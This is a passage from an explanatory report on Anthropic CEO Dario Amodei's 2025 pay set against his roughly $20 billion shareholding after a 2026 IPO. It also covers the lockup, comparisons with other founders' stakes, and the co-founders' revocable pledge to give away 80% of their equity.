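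The Chinese news portal Phoenix (凤凰网) was more careful. In *Anthropic CEO去年收入1800万美元* ("Anthropic CEO earned $18 million last year", 2026), it correctly reported that Amodei's pay was below the S&P 500 average of $22.8 million but compared well with that of some famous peers. It also put investors' valuation of Anthropic at $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion, a little less than the figure of over $2 trillion in the Reuters story.

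By October 7, the Business Index newsletter's *Anthropic's Amodei Earned $18 Million but Pledged 80% of His Stake* (2026) had called the pay "weirdly middle-of-the-pack" and said the real money was in his stake, whose value nobody outside the company could yet measure.

The public filing of October 26 gave that number, and news coverage shifted to it within hours. Gerut's article for Fortune that day led with seven founders sharing up to $200 billion, and her main comparison was with SpaceX, where Musk's awards are far larger than everyone else's. Lichtenberg, also at Fortune, calculated what each founder was worth. Dina's article in The Next Web covered the pledge to give most of that wealth away.

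The October 6 stories mentioned Pichai's security bill but not Amodei's, and Lin later wrote a separate story about the cost of guarding Amodei. That cost changes the original comparison more than any of the rewrites did. Amodei earned 1.6 times as much as Pichai in the published totals, but about seven times as much without security and flights.

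## Annual pay compared with the founders' shareholdings

Dario Amodei held about 240.6 million Anthropic shares shortly before the IPO, worth about $20 billion at the offering price of $83. His reported pay for 2025, $17,958,298, was less than 0.1% of that amount. He and the other six co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but the pledges are not legally binding.

### Pay as a flow, ownership as a stock

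Economists call pay a **flow** because it builds up over a period, and wealth a **stock** (not in the sense of company shares) because it exists at a given moment. If a nurse earns $90,000 a year and owns a $900,000 house, a 10% rise in house prices makes her richer by a full year's pay, but her pay stays the same.

The distinction between pay and wealth is harder to see in Amodei's case because Anthropic equity is part of both. His options and RSUs count as pay in the year they are granted and become part of his holding as they vest. But they make up only 2.8 million of his 240.6 million shares, and he holds the rest directly or through trusts. Some of the rest may have come from earlier awards, but founders usually buy most of their shares when they set up a company, for a fraction of a cent each, and pay tables don't include those purchases.

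### The size and value of Amodei's holding

The S-1's ownership table lists Amodei as holding 240,637,980 shares as of September 30, 2026, including options and RSUs that he could turn into shares within 60 days. Lichtenberg calculates that this is about 1.4% of the company on a fully diluted basis. It is the second-smallest holding among the seven founders. Tom Brown has the largest, with 244.2 million shares, and Sam McCandlish the smallest, with 231.8 million. The founders' stakes are nearly equal, but the difference between Brown's and McCandlish's was worth about $1 billion at the IPO price.

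| Share price | Value of Amodei's holding | Multiple of his 2025 pay |
|---|---|---|
| $58.90, funding round of spring 2026 | $14.2 billion | 789 |
| $83.00, IPO price | $20.0 billion | 1,112 |
| $97.17, first-day close | $23.4 billion | 1,302 |
| $121.04, close on December 3, 2026 | $29.1 billion | 1,622 |

These values include Amodei's options without subtracting what he must pay to exercise them. This makes little difference, because excluding the options entirely would only lower the $20.0 billion to $19.8 billion.

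Each one-dollar change in the share price changes the value of Amodei's holding by about $241 million, which is 13 times his reported pay for 2025. His holding lost $3.4 billion on paper between the opening trade and the close on the first day.

Estimates of the founders' wealth go out of date just as quickly. In *British-born Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark is a multi-billionaire*, Lake (2026) put Clark's fortune at $23.3 billion on November 24. His 242.3 million shares would be worth that much at about $96 each, but they had closed at $87.64 the day before. If the estimate covers only those shares, it was already about $2 billion too high.

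The share count may have changed a little since September. Lichtenberg reports that the S-1 named all seven founders as sellers in the IPO but left the number of shares blank. Based on the figures in Anthropic's closing notice, existing shareholders sold roughly 23 million shares for a total of about $1.9 billion. Even if Amodei had sold all of those shares himself, he would have kept 90% of his holding. If the seven founders had sold them in equal parts, each would have received about $270 million, or 15 times Amodei's pay for 2025.

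In the other direction, the count leaves out awards that vest later, but including them would add less than 2%.

### The shares he votes but does not own

The ownership table also lists under Amodei's name another 4.6 million shares that belong to donor-advised funds. A **donor-advised fund** is an account run by a charity, which legally owns the money or shares the donor puts into it. The donor can usually take a tax deduction right away and later recommends which other charities should receive grants.

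Amodei votes the 4.6 million shares under two irrevocable proxies, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. The proxies give him permission to cast the charities' votes, and the charities can't withdraw that permission.

Press reports differ on who donated the shares. Lichtenberg writes that Amodei "no longer owns them", which implies that he gave them away. Dina writes that they are shares "that others give" to two charity funds. The answer matters for judging his generosity, because the shares were worth about $380 million at the IPO price, more than 20 times his 2025 pay. If his colleagues donated them, the table shows only that Amodei has extra votes. In both accounts he can't spend the money, so it doesn't belong in an estimate of his wealth.

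### Whether Amodei can live off his shares

Courtney Yu's remark that founders can live off the equity they already own is easily true of Amodei, even if he keeps his pledge. The 20% he would keep is about 48 million shares, worth $4 billion at the IPO price. Selling 1% of those shares each year at that price would bring in $40 million before tax, more than twice his reported pay for 2025 and 28 times his new salary.

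Amodei can't sell his shares yet because of the **lockup**, an agreement that stops existing shareholders from selling for a set period after an IPO. Banks ask for one so that heavy selling doesn't push down the price. Canelakes reports that the co-founders' lockup lasts up to 365 days from November 18, 2026, but could end earlier, after Anthropic publishes its results for the third quarter of 2027. They can sell some of their shares around day 180, in mid-May 2027. Most other holders can sell freely after 180 days at the latest.

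Until then, Amodei's salary may be a significant part of his spending money, unless he sold shares in the IPO or privately before it. He could hold $20 billion of shares and still depend on his salary for a few months.

Yu also said that founders "typically don't take in a lot in annual compensation." This is less true of Amodei, whose total for 2025 was about the same as the S&P 500 median and whose awards for 2026 were much larger.

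### Amodei's share compared with other founders' shares

Yu also expected that having six co-founders might leave Amodei with a smaller share of the IPO wealth than his peers. In percentage terms, his share is much smaller.

Bill Gates owned about 45% of Microsoft after its IPO in 1986, and Mark Zuckerberg owned about 28% of Facebook, now Meta, shortly before its IPO in 2012. Those percentages count outstanding shares. Measured the same way, Amodei owns about 1.8% of Anthropic rather than 1.4%, still less than a fifteenth of Zuckerberg's stake. A typical founder would be a fairer comparison, since Gates and Zuckerberg are famous partly because they kept so much of their companies. But Amodei's stake is small even compared with Jensen Huang's in Nvidia, which has had more than a quarter of a century to shrink since that company went public. Walter (2026), in *Your Startup Has a Jensen Huang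 Problem*, puts Huang's current stake at about 3.6%.

The number of co-founders explains only part of the gap. Facebook had five founders, but they didn't divide the company equally. Even if Amodei held the shares of all seven Anthropic founders, he would have about 1.69 billion, or 13% of the shares outstanding, less than half of Zuckerberg's percentage. Much of the rest went to investors, because Anthropic sold shares long before it went public to pay for the enormous amounts of computing power needed to train and run large AI models.

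In dollars, however, the two stakes were close. Zuckerberg's was worth about $19 billion at Facebook's offering price, slightly less than Amodei's at Anthropic's, though adjusting for inflation since 2012 would put Zuckerberg ahead. Amodei's far smaller percentage was worth about as much because investors valued Anthropic at about 14 times as much as Facebook. Yu was right about Amodei's share of the wealth, but having six co-founders did not leave Amodei with an unusually small fortune.

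### What the founders have pledged

Anthropic wrote in the S-1 that its co-founders "have each pledged to dedicate 80% of their personal equity" to philanthropic causes. Amodei had described the pledge in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay about the risks of AI. Anthropic referred to this essay when Reuters asked about the 80% figure in October.

In the essay, Amodei argues that people who grow rich from AI have a duty to help with the economic harm it may cause. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) quotes his warning of a concentration of wealth so extreme that it "will break society." KSL quotes his complaint that many wealthy people, especially in technology, have adopted a "cynical and nihilistic attitude" toward philanthropy. The essay explains why he wants to give, but it was a poor answer to a reporter's question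 about the pledge, which doesn't specify when the founders will give or to whom.

In the S-1, Anthropic describes the founders' charitable pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent that are not legally binding. Canelakes reports that the timing, amounts and recipients remain undecided. According to Sataua, the founders could give to charities directly or use private foundations, donor-advised funds or other vehicles.

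How soon charities receive the money depends partly on where Amodei puts the pledged shares. A private foundation in the United States generally has to pay out about 5% of its assets a year, but a donor-advised fund has no such minimum. Amodei could fulfill his pledge by putting all the shares into a donor-advised fund, and working charities could still wait decades for the money.

The Associated Press valued the pledge at $112 billion at the IPO price in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), published by ABC News. That is 80% of the founders' 1.69 billion shares, or about 1.35 billion shares, at $83 each. Sataua's estimate of nearly $80 billion uses the same shares at the spring funding price. At the December 3 close, those shares were worth $163 billion. Amodei's part of the pledge was worth $16 billion at the IPO price.

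The pledge covers more shares than Anthropic sold in its record-breaking IPO, so charities probably couldn't sell them all at once for anything like those prices. Giving slowly would therefore be sensible, but it would be hard to distinguish from putting it off. If Amodei gave his $16 billion over 20 years, he would give about $800 million a year, or 44 times his reported pay for 2025.

The founders would lose little influence by giving away shares. Sataua reports that a founder retains a say over the controlling Class F share by keeping 2% of the Class A shares he or she had at the IPO. The pledge would leave Amodei with 20%, ten times that threshold.

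### Whether they will do it

Because of the lockup, the lack of large gifts so far is not a sign of bad faith. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 20 that at least one co-founder would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a savings program for children, but he gave no amount in the remarks ABC News reported.

Some evidence suggests that Amodei was interested in giving before he became wealthy. Jared Kaplan recalls that when they were doctoral students, they shared a car to an event and spent the ride discussing which charitable causes could do the most good. Kaplan told the story in April 2025, well before the IPO, though the company was already worth tens of billions of dollars.

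Other technology executives have a less encouraging record of giving away their fortunes. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told the Associated Press that few have "actually managed to empty the safe." He still sees reason to expect more from AI's new donors, whose belief that the technology brings both extreme danger and great promise should make them act sooner. That seems plausible for people who have written at length about the danger. But a founder with the same beliefs might keep the money for a future emergency, and a revocable pledge would not prevent that.

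### Whether the pledge should change how people judge his pay

The case for taking the pledge into account is that many people object to high executive pay because it widens the gap between rich and poor, so what an executive does with the money matters. The S-1's wording covers the founders' personal equity in general, which would include equity they receive as pay. Applied to the $13.3 million of stock and options in Amodei's 2025 total, the pledge would send $10.6 million to charity and leave him $7.3 million, more than a third of it spent on his security. Someone who compares him with a chief executive who keeps everything could fairly say that the $18 million overstates how much he gained.

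That argument concerns what Amodei does with his wealth, but a pay table covers what the company gives him. The cost to Anthropic's shareholders is the same whether he gives his shares to charity or sells them and spends the money on himself. If the board paid him more because he is generous, it would in effect be donating shareholders' money to causes that he alone selects. Anthropic can already give more openly through its own charitable fund, the Public Benefit Fund, which is separate from the founders' promises.

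Choosing which causes to fund is valuable in itself, because a person who directs $16 billion of grants has a lot of influence over universities, research groups and public debate, even if he spends none of the money on himself. Critics of inequality often worry about this kind of power as much as about consumption, and the pledge doesn't reduce it. The public also bears part of the cost, because a donor who gives away shares generally avoids the capital gains tax he would owe if he sold them.

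Amodei's pledge would leave him with only a fifth of any gain in his shares, but a board that worries about his financial reasons to put the share price ahead of safety should treat them as roughly the same with or without it. A one-dollar rise in the price would add $48 million to the value of the shares he plans to keep, almost three times his 2025 pay, and another $193 million to the shares he plans to give away. If he believes his giving will do a lot of good, he has a reason to want a higher price for those shares too, and he could feel comfortable with that reason.

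The new awards and the raise in 2026 all came after the January essay, so the timing also gives no sign that the pledge held down his pay.

The arguments against counting the pledge are stronger for the $18 million. Whether that amount was reasonable depends on what Anthropic got for it and what it would have had to pay someone else, and the pledge affects neither. The pledge is much more relevant to the $20 billion holding, where it could eventually greatly reduce how much of the wealth from Anthropic's success the founders keep. Even there, a revocable promise should count for less than shares Amodei has already given away.

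As a director and officer of a listed company, Amodei has to publicly report gifts of its shares to the SEC, normally within two business days. But if he gives to a donor-advised fund, the report will show only the transfer to the fund. The charities that run these funds publish their grants without linking them to individual accounts, so outsiders may never learn when his money reached people who needed it.
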